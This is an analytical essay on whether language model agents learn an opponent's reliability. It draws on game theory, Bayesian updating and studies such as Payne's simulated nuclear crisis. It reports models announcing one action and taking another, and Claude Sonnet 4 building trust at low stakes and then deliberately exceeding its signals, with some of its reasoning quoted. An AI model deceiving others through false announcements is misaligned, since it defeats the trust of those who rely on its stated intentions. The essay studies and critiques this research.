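# Do language model agents learn how reliable an opponent is?

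## What does it mean for an agent to learn an opponent's reliability?

A language model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, decides what to do next. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as the agent's central controller. Other software gives the model a description of the situation and carries out the action it writes. People have begun to use such agents for negotiation and policy work. The agents often state their intentions before they act, but nothing obliges them to do as they said. Researchers have therefore started to test whether an agent learns how far to believe an opponent's next announcement from the opponent's past announcements and actions.

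Suppose two agents, A and B, run the irrigation pumps of neighbouring farms that share a reservoir. Each evening both announce how much water they will take the next morning, and neither sees how much the other takes until both have pumped. For ten days B announces the same modest amount. On the six wet days it takes that amount, but on three of the four dry days it takes far more. Tomorrow will be dry, and B has just announced the modest amount again.

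B's announcement is a signal, which is what an agent says it will do before it acts. It is also what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that binds no one and has no direct effect on payoffs. B's signal-to-action record pairs its ten past signals with the actions that followed. From that record, A can estimate B's reliability, the probability that B's action will match its signal. Seven matches in ten suggest a reliability of about 0.7. But reliability may differ with the stakes, and B's action has matched its signal on only one dry day in four, so the overall figure would mislead A tomorrow.

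Resolve is an opponent's readiness to follow through on its larger aims and threats, and it can be high when reliability is low. Suppose B has also warned that it will never let its orchard die, and all summer it has pumped whatever the trees needed. Then its warning about the orchard is a good guide to what it will do, even though its evening announcements in dry weather are not. A would make a serious mistake if it concluded from the broken announcements that B bluffs about everything. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) separates reliability from resolve in a simulated nuclear crisis between language models. The models rated each other on whether recent actions matched signals, and separately on whether the opponent followed through on its stated objectives.

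### Where an agent can keep what it learns

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes an agent's activity as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, may retrieve something from memory, computes an action, receives feedback and may then revise its memory. The language model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay the same from one round to the next. So whatever A found out about B by day ten has to reach the model again on day eleven, usually as text.

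The simplest way to do this is to put the history into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) listed every past round of a two-player game in sentences such as "You played action B, and Player 1 played action B", followed by the points earned. The model then had to give its next action as a single letter. Because a full list contains no conclusions, the model has to work out again at every move what the past rounds imply about the opponent. Not every experiment supplies the full list. Payne's simulation gave recent turns more weight and let older ones fade, except where an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions, so some of what might look like a model's long memory for betrayal was the designer's choice.

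An agent can also write notes to itself. Notes are shorter than a record and already contain a judgement, so a bad judgement can remain after the evidence for it is gone. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 and explained it in a sentence or two, for example "Announced CHEAP but defected to EXPENSIVE". The software placed these notes in the prompt for the next round's plan. The prompt for that round's choice included the plan and the group's announcements but not the notes, so distrust could affect the choice only through the plan.

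The remaining place an agent can store what it learns is the model's weights. Changing them takes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares memory in the weights with memory held outside the model. Developers can read, correct and delete a text file fairly easily, but information in the weights is much harder to find, and correcting it may require training the model again.

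Most experiments on opponents' signals test only the first two places, history in the prompt and notes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) also fine-tuned a model on past games of hide-and-seek. So when researchers report that an agent failed to learn about its opponent, they have usually found that a model with fixed weights made poor use of the text available to it. If the software clears that text when the game ends, A will start next season with no record of B, however much it had learned.

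### From the record to the payoff

Learning about an opponent is useful only if it changes something. Xie and colleagues set out the steps as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

Their game had no announcements, so the history consisted of past actions and payoffs. Where opponents also send signals, the history includes those. The forecast is the agent's prediction of the opponent's next action, ideally with a probability. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is right. The agent then acts, the opponent's actual action determines the payoff, and the completed round becomes part of the history.

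A numerical version of the reservoir example shows how much the early steps matter. Suppose A can either rely on B's announcement or order a tanker of water. Relying on B is worth 4 points to A if B keeps its word and nothing if it does not. The tanker is worth 2 points either way. If A believes B will keep its word with probability *p*, relying on B is worth 4*p* on average, so A should rely on B when *p* is above one half and order the tanker when *p* is below one half.

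With the pooled figure of 0.7, A expects 2.8 points from relying on B, so it relies. With the dry-day figure of 0.25, A expects only 1 point and should order the tanker. Both figures come from the same ten days of evidence, but only the second takes the weather into account, and B gains when A ignores the weather. Opponent modelling means estimating how another agent chooses and then using that estimate.

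The chain as drawn simplifies by covering one round at a time. A might take less water today because it expects B to return the favour next week. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that agents which only predict the next move and respond to it should not be expected to reach outcomes that depend on later rewards and punishments. To reach those outcomes, an agent needs to forecast how the opponent would react to the agent's conduct over many rounds.

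### Four things that "the agent updated" can mean

On day eleven, a researcher could report that A had updated if A wrote that it trusted B less, forecast B's next action more accurately, changed its behavior by ordering the tanker, or earned more. Each of these can happen without the others, and the experiments contain some clear cases of this.

One comes from the Diner's Dilemma, a game that Shi and colleagues used. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and the cheap dish gives $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains $5 of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra $6, which is $1.20. The switch is therefore worth $3.80 whatever the others order, even though everyone is better off if all order the cheap dish ($3 each) than if all order the expensive one ($2 each).

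An agent that always orders the expensive dish makes the best single-round choice when the other diners are liars, even if it hasn't noticed that they are. It would order the same dish if they were honest.

When Shi and colleagues mixed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, nearly all the agents of both models announced cheap and ordered expensive in the first round. By the fourth round they announced expensive and ordered it. Their trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, which was a sensible response to signals that had become accurate. Their orders stayed the same, as did their earnings of 2.00 a round, so the updating is visible only in the trust they reported and not in their play.

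Groups made up entirely of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, breaking their announcements about 98% of the time. They earned 2.99 on average, almost the most that a cooperating table can get, but their trust in one another stayed close to 1, the bottom of the scale.

That result also shows a problem with the trust scale. A score of 1 meant "will definitely defect/lie", which combines two behaviors that can occur separately. The Llama agents lied almost constantly but hardly ever defected, so no score on the scale describes them. They were also very easy to predict. In a game with two actions, a signal that is nearly always false is as informative as one that is nearly always true, because the listener can reverse it. An agent can therefore give an opponent a low trust score and still predict its actions very accurately, so the score should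 not be used as a measure of prediction accuracy.

More generally, payoff is weak evidence of learning because an agent can play many games well without any knowledge of the opponent. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B pays 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on what the opponent does, and action A pays 4.2 or 4.4. A model that always answered B would play perfectly without having learned anything about the opponent. If the payoffs of a two-action game are independent random draws, then in half of all games one action beats the other whatever the opponent does.

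Even where the opponent's choice matters, the best response depends only on whether the forecast is above or below a threshold. At the reservoir, where the threshold is one half, A should rely on B whether the forecast is 0.55 or 0.99. Xie and colleagues make the same point about their own game, which has the same threshold, and conclude that better play does not show that an agent models its opponent.

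A change in behaviour is somewhat stronger evidence of learning, though it too has simpler explanations. If A orders a tanker after any bad day and relies on B after any good one, its actions will respond to B's conduct even though A holds no estimate of B. Shi and colleagues found that some of their agents quickly stopped making false announcements once they had seen the results, but acknowledge that this could reflect simple rules of thumb triggered by the prompt rather than real strategic learning.

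Written reports of distrust deserve at least as much caution. In the same study, the prompt listed every player's announcement and action just above the request for trust scores. A model could mark down a liar by restating a mismatch it had just read, which would show that it can compare two lines of text, but not whether it expects the next signal to be false. In one of Payne's games, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent had "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps", but its forecast in the same passage was badly wrong. It predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation, and the opponent chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

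A model's statements can be a poor guide to its own behaviour. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asked models how people with particular traits would behave in a game about trusting a partner with money, then had the same models play those people. The models often played differently from what they had predicted. I would not give the result too much weight, because the models were small or middling ones that newer systems have long overtaken, and the beliefs were about the characters they were playing rather than an opponent. But it does suggest that a stated belief needs checking against behaviour.

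Forecasts are the most direct of the four measures, because a researcher can score them against what the opponent went on to do. But an agent may forecast well and still not act on the forecast. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this in three openly available models. They asked each model what it believed about its opponent and trained a simple statistical probe to extract the same information from the model's internal activity just before it chose. The extracted beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tests, but the models failed to act on them. Choosing the best response to the extracted belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the repeated games. For Llama 3.1 70B, responding this way would have secured 96% of the available improvement. The model's actual play got only about a third of the way from random choice to the best possible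 play.

An agent that knows its opponent is unreliable but plays as before is failing to act on its beliefs, as people sometimes do. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had volunteers play 14 short games and also say what they expected their opponents to do. The volunteers' stated expectations showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did. According to the working-paper version, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

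## What would a correct update look like?

To judge whether an agent's forecast is wrong, a researcher needs to know what forecast the record supported. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These rescaled values are the updated probabilities (the posterior).

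### Counting kept signals

Suppose A starts with no idea how reliable an opponent is, so that every reliability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the opponent's reliability stays fixed, and it has kept *m* of its *n* signals, Bayes' rule gives:

estimated reliability = (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The effect is as if A had seen one extra match and one extra miss before the record began. With no record the estimate is one half, and a single match raises it only to two thirds. Using the raw share of matches would give an estimate of 100% after that one match, which is far too confident.

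The estimate depends only on the two counts, so A can keep those and forget the individual rounds. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) built simple software agents, without language models, that judged each other's honesty this way. Each agent's opinion of another consisted of two numbers, roughly how many honest and how many dishonest statements it believed the other had made.

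Two numbers are not enough when reliability varies with the stakes. Suppose a third farm, C, also draws on the reservoir. On wet days, when little is at stake, C has done what it signalled 8 times out of 10. On dry days, when much more is at stake, it has done so 1 time out of 4. As before, relying on a neighbour's word is worth 4 points if the neighbour keeps it, and the tanker is worth 2 points either way.

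| C's record | Signals kept | Estimated reliability | Expected points from relying on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 9 of 14 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Wet days | 8 of 10 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Dry days | 1 of 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1.3 |

If tomorrow is dry, A should order the tanker, but an agent that pools the wet and dry days will rely on C. Four dry days are not much evidence, but they are enough here, because under the same assumptions the chance that C's true dry-day reliability is above one half is about 19%. A more refined calculation would also use the wet days to raise the dry-day estimate somewhat, depending on how similarly A expects C to behave in wet and dry weather.

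### Accidents

A neighbour can also miss a signal because a valve stuck. Suppose an honest neighbour misses 10% of its signals by accident, a liar misses 60%, and one neighbour in ten is a liar. Among 1,000 neighbours, 60 of the 100 liars and 90 of the 900 honest ones miss their first signal. So after one miss, the chance that A is dealing with a liar is 60 in 150, or 40%. Of those 150 neighbours, 36 liars and 9 honest ones miss again, so a second miss raises the chance to 36 in 45, or 80%.

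A's forecast changes less than its suspicion because even a liar keeps 40% of its signals. The forecast probability that the neighbour keeps its next signal starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.70 after one miss, 0.50 after two and 0.42 after three. A should therefore still rely on the neighbour after the first miss, even though its suspicion has quadrupled.

Trust recovers slowly after a miss. In this example, each miss multiplies the odds that the opponent is a liar by six, and each kept signal multiplies them by four ninths, so it takes a little over two kept signals to cancel one miss. This calculation assumes that accidents are independent. If a valve that stuck today will probably stick again tomorrow, the second miss is weaker evidence of lying.

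### Which conditional probability?

To forecast, A needs the probability that an opponent will do what it signalled, given the signal it has just sent. The share of the opponent's severe actions that went beyond what it had signalled is a different figure, though it can look very similar.

Suppose a neighbour announces a modest draw on 40 days, keeps to it on 36 and pumps heavily on the other 4. On one more day it announces a heavy draw and makes one. Four of its five heavy draws (80%) exceeded what it had announced. But it kept 90% of its modest announcements, and the chance that it will keep the next one is 37/42, or 0.88, under the counting rule. An agent that hears "modest" should therefore expect a heavy draw with a probability of about 12%, not 80%.

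The 80% figure describes how often heavy pumping came without warning, which may matter to someone deciding whether to keep a reserve. But it can't be used for forecasting, because it leaves out the days when the neighbour announced a modest draw and made one. Payne's crisis simulation, where the accuracy of signals depended on the stakes, requires the same care.

### Limited memory

A can forget the individual rounds without losing useful information only if its counts already separate the cases that matter. If A records only that C "kept 9 of 14", it cannot recover the dry-day figure later. Enßlin and colleagues studied software agents that also kept only compressed summaries of what they had heard. The lost information contributed to echo chambers, self-deception and group opinions that stopped changing, and the researchers expected it to make agents easier to manipulate.

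Some forgetting is sensible, because opponents change. Suppose A counts each round 80% as much as the round after it. A miss from ten rounds ago then has about a tenth of the weight of a fresh one, so A notices a change in behavior quickly. But the whole record then counts as at most five rounds of evidence, so A's estimate can never rise above 6/7, or about 0.86, however long the opponent behaves well. The best rate of forgetting depends on how often opponents change, which A would also have to learn.

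### Deadlines

The counting rule also assumes that the opponent has the same reasons to keep its word tomorrow as it had yesterday, which may not be true near a known end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied this with a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors, one market at a time. Each competitor enters or stays out. If it enters, the monopolist either fights, for instance by cutting prices, or gives way. Nobody makes announcements, so the competitors estimate the monopolist's willingness to fight rather than its reliability.

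An ordinary monopolist gets 0 in a market where it gives way, −1 where it fights, and more than 1 where the competitor stays out. A competitor gets 0 by staying out. If it enters, it gets *b* when the monopolist gives way and *b* − 1 when the monopolist fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. It should therefore enter when the chance of a fight is below *b*.

If everyone knows these payoffs, the monopolist cannot build a reputation for fighting. In the last market it has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. The competitor in the second-to-last market can foresee this and enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market, back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox because it seems so unlike how firms behave.

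Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. A weak monopolist then has a reason to fight early, because giving way once would reveal its weakness to every later competitor. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong can keep competitors out while more than ten markets remain.

They work through the case where *b* is one half and the chance of a strong monopolist is 10%. With five or more markets left, both a weak and a strong monopolist would certainly fight, so a fight is no evidence either way. The probability that the monopolist is strong should stay at 10%, however many such fights occur. By their formulas, the chance of a fight is 80% with four markets left. With three left it is 40%, so the competitor should enter. If the monopolist then fights, the probability that it is strong rises to 25%, and another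 fight in the next market would raise it to 50%.

Suppose that 20 early competitors had entered by mistake and the monopolist had fought them all. The counting rule would put the chance of another fight at 21/22, or 0.95, so a competitor using it would stay out with three markets left. If nobody had tested the monopolist since, the correct figure would still be 0.4. To get this right, an agent has to work out what a bluffer would do at this point in the game.

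The result depends on the monopolist caring about later markets. If it cares little about them, a weak monopolist gives way at the first challenge, so a single fight would prove that the monopolist was strong. The competitor may also have a reputation to protect, if the monopolist is unsure whether the competitor would profit from entering even if it had to fight. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in, at a cost to both.

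### Trust built in order to be spent

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Actions are the only way to communicate reliability, so people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long partnership without a binding contract, but people can also benefit from building such a reputation and then, in some situations, exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, conclude that in politics an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend.

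In their example, a board fills a post each year for five years. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 a year to the board. An abler one is worth 1 in any year he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 in any year he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference. For a single year, it should hire the safe candidate. Over five years, it can do better with the abler one, because even if he disagrees with the board, he will follow its policy for the first three years to keep the job. If he disagrees, he follows it with probability one half in the fourth year and does as he likes in the fifth.

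After four good years, the counting rule gives a 5/6 chance of a fifth, but the correct chance is one half. The board was still right to hire him in the earlier years, since good conduct is worth having even from someone who is pretending, but it can use a correct update to decide when to stop hiring him.

Rising stakes can serve the same purpose as a deadline. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, modelled an adviser who reports to a decision maker who may have a hidden bias. When the potential conflict is large, the arrangement that suits both best starts with unimportant decisions and moves on to important ones. A biased decision maker acts against her own interest early on, because the adviser would otherwise stop telling her the truth before the decisions she cares about most. With two decisions, and a bias as large as the gap between the two possible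 states of the world, she gains under their payoffs from behaving well in the first decision only if the second is at least four times as important. A perfect record on small decisions is then weak evidence of how she will act on large ones.

### How closely do language models follow Bayes' rule?

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly against the counting rule. It showed them 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and compared the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip with (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. In a second test, larger models were better at inferring a film viewer's tastes from past ratings, but their predictions of the next rating were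 not reliably better. All seven models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so current systems may not make the same errors.

Other researchers have measured whether a model's revisions correlate with the correct ones. Using such a measure, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models were more consistent. Sobotka and colleagues applied it to strategic games, where updating was roughly Bayesian at first but deteriorated over long interactions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct posteriors, and deviations persisted even when the models were instructed to follow Bayes' rule. A serious limitation of correlation here is that a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would score perfectly.

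In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants judging an AI system's accuracy revised their estimates in the right direction but only half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Language models can instead update too much. When models chose experiments in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the first results seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief, although later revisions were better calibrated. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior should have ended at 0.74 after seeing new evidence but ended at 0.51, as if it had never held the prior.

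At the reservoir, an agent making this error would ignore how rare liars are and treat the two kinds of neighbour as equally likely. After one miss, it would put the chance of a liar at 86% instead of 40%. Its forecast that the neighbour would keep the next signal would fall to 0.47, and it would stop trusting a neighbour who was probably honest.

The most recent of these tests suggests that whether a model updates correctly depends largely on whether it can calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on the game of 20 Questions and on an invented protein-classification task, with made-up terms and random probabilities so that the models could not rely on memory. Without reasoning, models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posteriors in cases with a known formula, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence.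 When they could also run code, they came close to the correct posteriors even where no exact formula was available.

A current agent that can reason and use tools should therefore be able to do the arithmetic needed to learn an opponent's reliability. But the protein task comes with a fixed set of hypotheses and definite probabilities linking each one to the evidence. An agent facing a rival has to come up with these itself, including the hypothesis that the rival is a liar who will behave well until the last week of the season.

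## Do models learn from a rival's broken signals in a simulated nuclear crisis?

The best-known evidence that models fail to learn comes from a crisis simulation published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but went further than it had signalled once the crisis turned nuclear. Payne reports that its rivals "failed to adapt to this pattern", although they had the evidence to see it. But there is also good evidence in the simulation that models read each other's conduct, and the published figures are consistent with several explanations other than a failure to learn.

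### How a turn worked

The players led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Developers have since replaced all three with newer models.

On every turn, each player chose one of 30 steps on an escalation ladder. Payne gave each step a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the players saw only the descriptions. Whoever chose the higher step gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline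 won.

Each turn began with reflection, in which the player assessed the situation and rated its rival's resolve and reliability (Payne calls the latter immediate credibility). The player then forecast which step of the ladder the rival would choose and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it wrote a signal, chose an action and explained how the action fitted its forecast.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says this structure made it possible to analyse the models' deception and prediction accuracy. An independent critique, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, replies that the structure is just the prompt Payne wrote, and that he treats the output of a role-play exercise as a finding about strategic behaviour. That objection matters less for learning, because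 Claude's rivals still had a record of its broken signals to learn from, whatever led Claude to break them.

Both players moved at the same time, and Payne gives conflicting accounts of what they could see. In one appendix, he calls the signal the only channel of communication within a turn and describes each player deciding whether to trust it. In the next appendix, he says neither player saw the other's signal until the following turn.

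If the second description is right, learning a rival's reliability was much less useful than it sounds. At the reservoir, A hears B's announcement in the evening and can discount it, but in Payne's game a player would have to forecast its rival's action before seeing the signal. Even a player that knew exactly how far Claude tended to overshoot its signals would have no current signal to adjust. It would have to forecast from Claude's past actions, with past signals as indirect clues at best.

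### What the players could remember

For each of the last five turns, the software showed a player what its rival had signalled, what the rival had done, and a verdict such as "MATCHED" or "MAJOR ESCALATION beyond signal". Payne describes this panel as raw data for judging credibility, but the software had already compared the signals with the actions. A player that rated its rival's credibility low might therefore only have been repeating the verdict, as with the trust scores in the Diner's Dilemma.

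Older turns dropped out of the panel, but any nuclear-level action that went far beyond the rival's signal stayed in view, with a percentage beside it that fell by about 15% a turn. The percentage was 52% after four turns and would be about 20% after ten.

The panel did not show kept signals or empty threats from more than five turns back. In a long game, players therefore saw only betrayals from that earlier period, with no count of kept signals to compare them with. Payne also writes that both players saw the complete history of the game, which does not fit his description of the panel.

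### How reliable were the players?

Payne counted a signal as kept if the action was within 50 points of it on the ladder. The ratings below are those each model's opponents gave it, and the forecast errors are those the model itself made.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
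| Action stopped short | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Reliability rated high | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Reliability rated "not credible" | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Resolve rated high | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Average forecast error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |

The ratings make some sense, since Gemini broke half its signals and earned far fewer high ratings than Claude or GPT-5.2. But when Claude broke a signal, it usually did more than it had announced, while GPT-5.2 usually did less. That difference matters a great deal to an opponent, yet the two models received almost identical reliability ratings.

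### Claude's pattern

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they were below 200 on the ladder, which covers actions from diplomacy to the forward deployment of nuclear weapons. Between 200 and 500, 27% of actions matched the signal and 70% went further. Above 500, 40% matched and 60% went further. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and then exploited it, and some of Claude's private reasoning supports this. In one game, Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit that mistake.

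In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for general readers, Payne (2026) describes the rivals' failure more mildly, saying they were "usually one step behind in catching on". A rival that always caught up one turn late would still be learning, unlike one that didn't adapt at all.

The percentages are a weak guide to what a rival could have learned. They appear to be based on turns grouped by the action Claude took, which the rival could not know in advance, like the earlier figure for heavy draws at the reservoir that mostly came without warning. Grouping by action also creates some of the pattern. A player whose actions randomly landed above or below its signals, equally often, would still seem to exceed its signals when its actions were high and fall short of them when its actions were low. Across all its turns, Claude went well beyond its signal about 18% of the time.

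The 50-point rule adds to the effect, if Payne used it here too. Steps on the conventional part of the ladder are at most 10 points apart, while steps between 250 and 950 are 100 to 150 points apart. Suppose a player always acts two steps above its signal. If it signals artillery exchanges (60) and launches a full-scale conventional assault (80), the signal counts as kept, but if it signals a nuclear test (250) and carries out a limited nuclear strike (450), the signal counts as broken. The second gap is arguably more serious, since a nuclear strike is a far bigger surprise than a larger ground attack, but the rule would make the same habit look honest at low levels and deceptive at high ones.

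Rivals also had few examples to learn from. Claude went well beyond its signal on about 34 of its roughly 190 turns, or between two and three times a game. Payne describes no memory that carried over between games, so each rival had no experience of the pattern before the first break in its game. In the case Payne uses to illustrate Claude's strategy, Claude signalled 175 and chose 850 on the last turn of a 40-turn game, so its opponent could not use what it had learned.

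### Forecasts without a learning curve

If rivals failed to learn, their forecasts of Claude should have been as bad late in a game as early on. Payne does not report whether they were. He gives each model's average error over the whole tournament, which doesn't show whether its forecasts improved, got worse or stayed the same.

On average, the actions of GPT-5.2's opponents were 43 points higher than it forecast. Payne writes that it kept expecting restraint "even as evidence accumulated", but the forecast he quotes in support comes from turn 2, when the model had little evidence. The average doesn't show whether its forecasts improved, because a model that started 100 points too low and ended with no bias could have the same average.

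It is also unclear whether an average error of 85 points is good. Payne compares the models with one another but not with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last action. A simple rule could do well against GPT-5.2 in the games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2's average action was 78. A forecaster who always guessed 80 would have missed by at most 80 points whenever GPT-5.2 chose a step between 0 and 125, without learning anything during the game.

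The comparison between models is uneven too. Gemini, which had the largest error, faced a deadline in 10 of its 14 appearances (counting both sides of its game against itself), compared with 6 of 14 for Claude. GPT-5.2's average error of 97 points was lowered by a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125. That game supplied 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts. If those missed by 30 points on average, its average error against other opponents was about 124 points.

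Payne also bases the claim on Claude winning all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline. But territory went to whichever player escalated further, so a rival that foresaw Claude's escalation and refused to match it would lose just as surely as one taken by surprise. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "precisely forecast opponent aggression" in those games and chose restraint anyway. That is hard to reconcile with his account of persistent wishful thinking, which implies that GPT-5.2 did not learn what Claude would do. His description of those games implies that it did learn this but did not act on it, like the models whose internal beliefs Sobotka and colleagues extracted.

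### Signs that models did learn

The strongest statistical evidence that opponents update comes from their ratings of GPT-5.2's resolve. In games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 was restrained, opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 43% of the time. In games with a deadline, its average action rose from 78 to 200, and opponents gave that rating 67% of the time. Payne concludes that opponents updated when GPT-5.2 started following through on its threats.

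This compares two sets of games, so it does not show opinions changing during a game. The difference could also come from the scenarios, since the deadline games included alarming text about regime collapse or a surprise attack. But if that text had made every model seem more determined, the other models' resolve ratings should have risen too. Claude's barely moved, from 46% to 47%, and Gemini's fell from 31% to 23%.

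A harder problem is that part of the rise may come from a change in raters. Without a deadline, 80 of the ratings GPT-5.2 received, or roughly two in five, came from its long game against itself. With a deadline, all its ratings came from Claude and Gemini. Leaving out the long game would show how much of the rise comes from this change.

Some of the models' written descriptions of each other are more persuasive. By turn 19 of one game, GPT-5.2 had concluded that Claude kept "discretion to jump rungs when it suits them", which is close to Payne's own description of Claude. In turn 7 of a game it went on to lose, GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept escalating beyond its stated intent, but wrongly attributed this to "poor self-calibration" rather than strategy. Claude wrote during one standoff that GPT-5.2's tactical signals were dishonest but its resolve over the territory seemed genuine. Claude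 was judging reliability and resolve separately, as A needed to do with B.

Other descriptions owe less to observation. On turn 3, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as having "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance", and attributed this to the opponent's leadership profile. That profile was part of the prompt, and it described the state's leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne presents GPT-5.2's assessment as one of those that "emerged organically", and Gemini may well have fitted it, but GPT-5.2 could have written it without watching Gemini play. Descriptions that refer to particular events, such as Claude's remark in another game that GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice on nuclear posturing, are better evidence of learning.

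### The Regime Survival game

Payne's most dramatic example of a misread opponent is a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a 20-turn limit. The prompt told both players that losing meant the destruction of their government. By turn 8, Gemini was writing that the nuclear threshold had been crossed. On turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote that its conventional position was degraded and that the time pressure might push it towards worst-case assumptions.

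On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and did so. On turn 18 it signalled a direct nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80).

On turn 19, Gemini forecast that its opponent, GPT-5.2 (playing as Alpha), would make an all-out conventional effort (100). It reasoned that full nuclear war would be economic suicide for GPT-5.2, and wrote that "a clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing". GPT-5.2, which was behind on territory with one turn to come, chose several tactical nuclear strikes combined with a threat of strategic ones (725). A random accident in the simulation then turned this into an attack on cities (1000), and the game ended.

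According to Payne, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploited it. The printed reasoning supports a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 was losing and acted to improve its position before the last turn. Its signal on turn 19 was also truthful, since it announced 725 and chose 725. But if signals were indeed hidden, Gemini could not see the announcement until it was too late.

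Gemini's forecast was slightly higher than its opponent's last action. Gemini had correctly learned from the recent record that GPT-5.2 sometimes threatened more than it carried out, but wrongly expected this pattern to continue when the game was about to end.

The same mistake is even clearer in a resource game between Claude and GPT-5.2, in which whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. On turn 15, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had shown "100% reliability over 5 turns", choosing a major conventional operation each time, and forecast another. The counting rule would have supported this forecast, since five matches in five give an estimate of 6/7, or 0.86. But GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a nuclear weapon and won. As with Kreps and Wilson's monopolist, the record came from earlier in the game, when the incentives were different.

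On turn 5 of First Strike Fear, a different game against GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of crying wolf "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it still forecast only a nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and another accident raised it to 1000. Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not factor it into its forecast.

That may be right, but it is hard to tell because players had to forecast a single action. If Gemini thought a threat was 60% likely and a strike 40% likely, it was correct both to name the threat and to worry about a strike. A forecast that gave a probability to each action would have shown whether the worry had any effect.

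### Accidents that looked like lies

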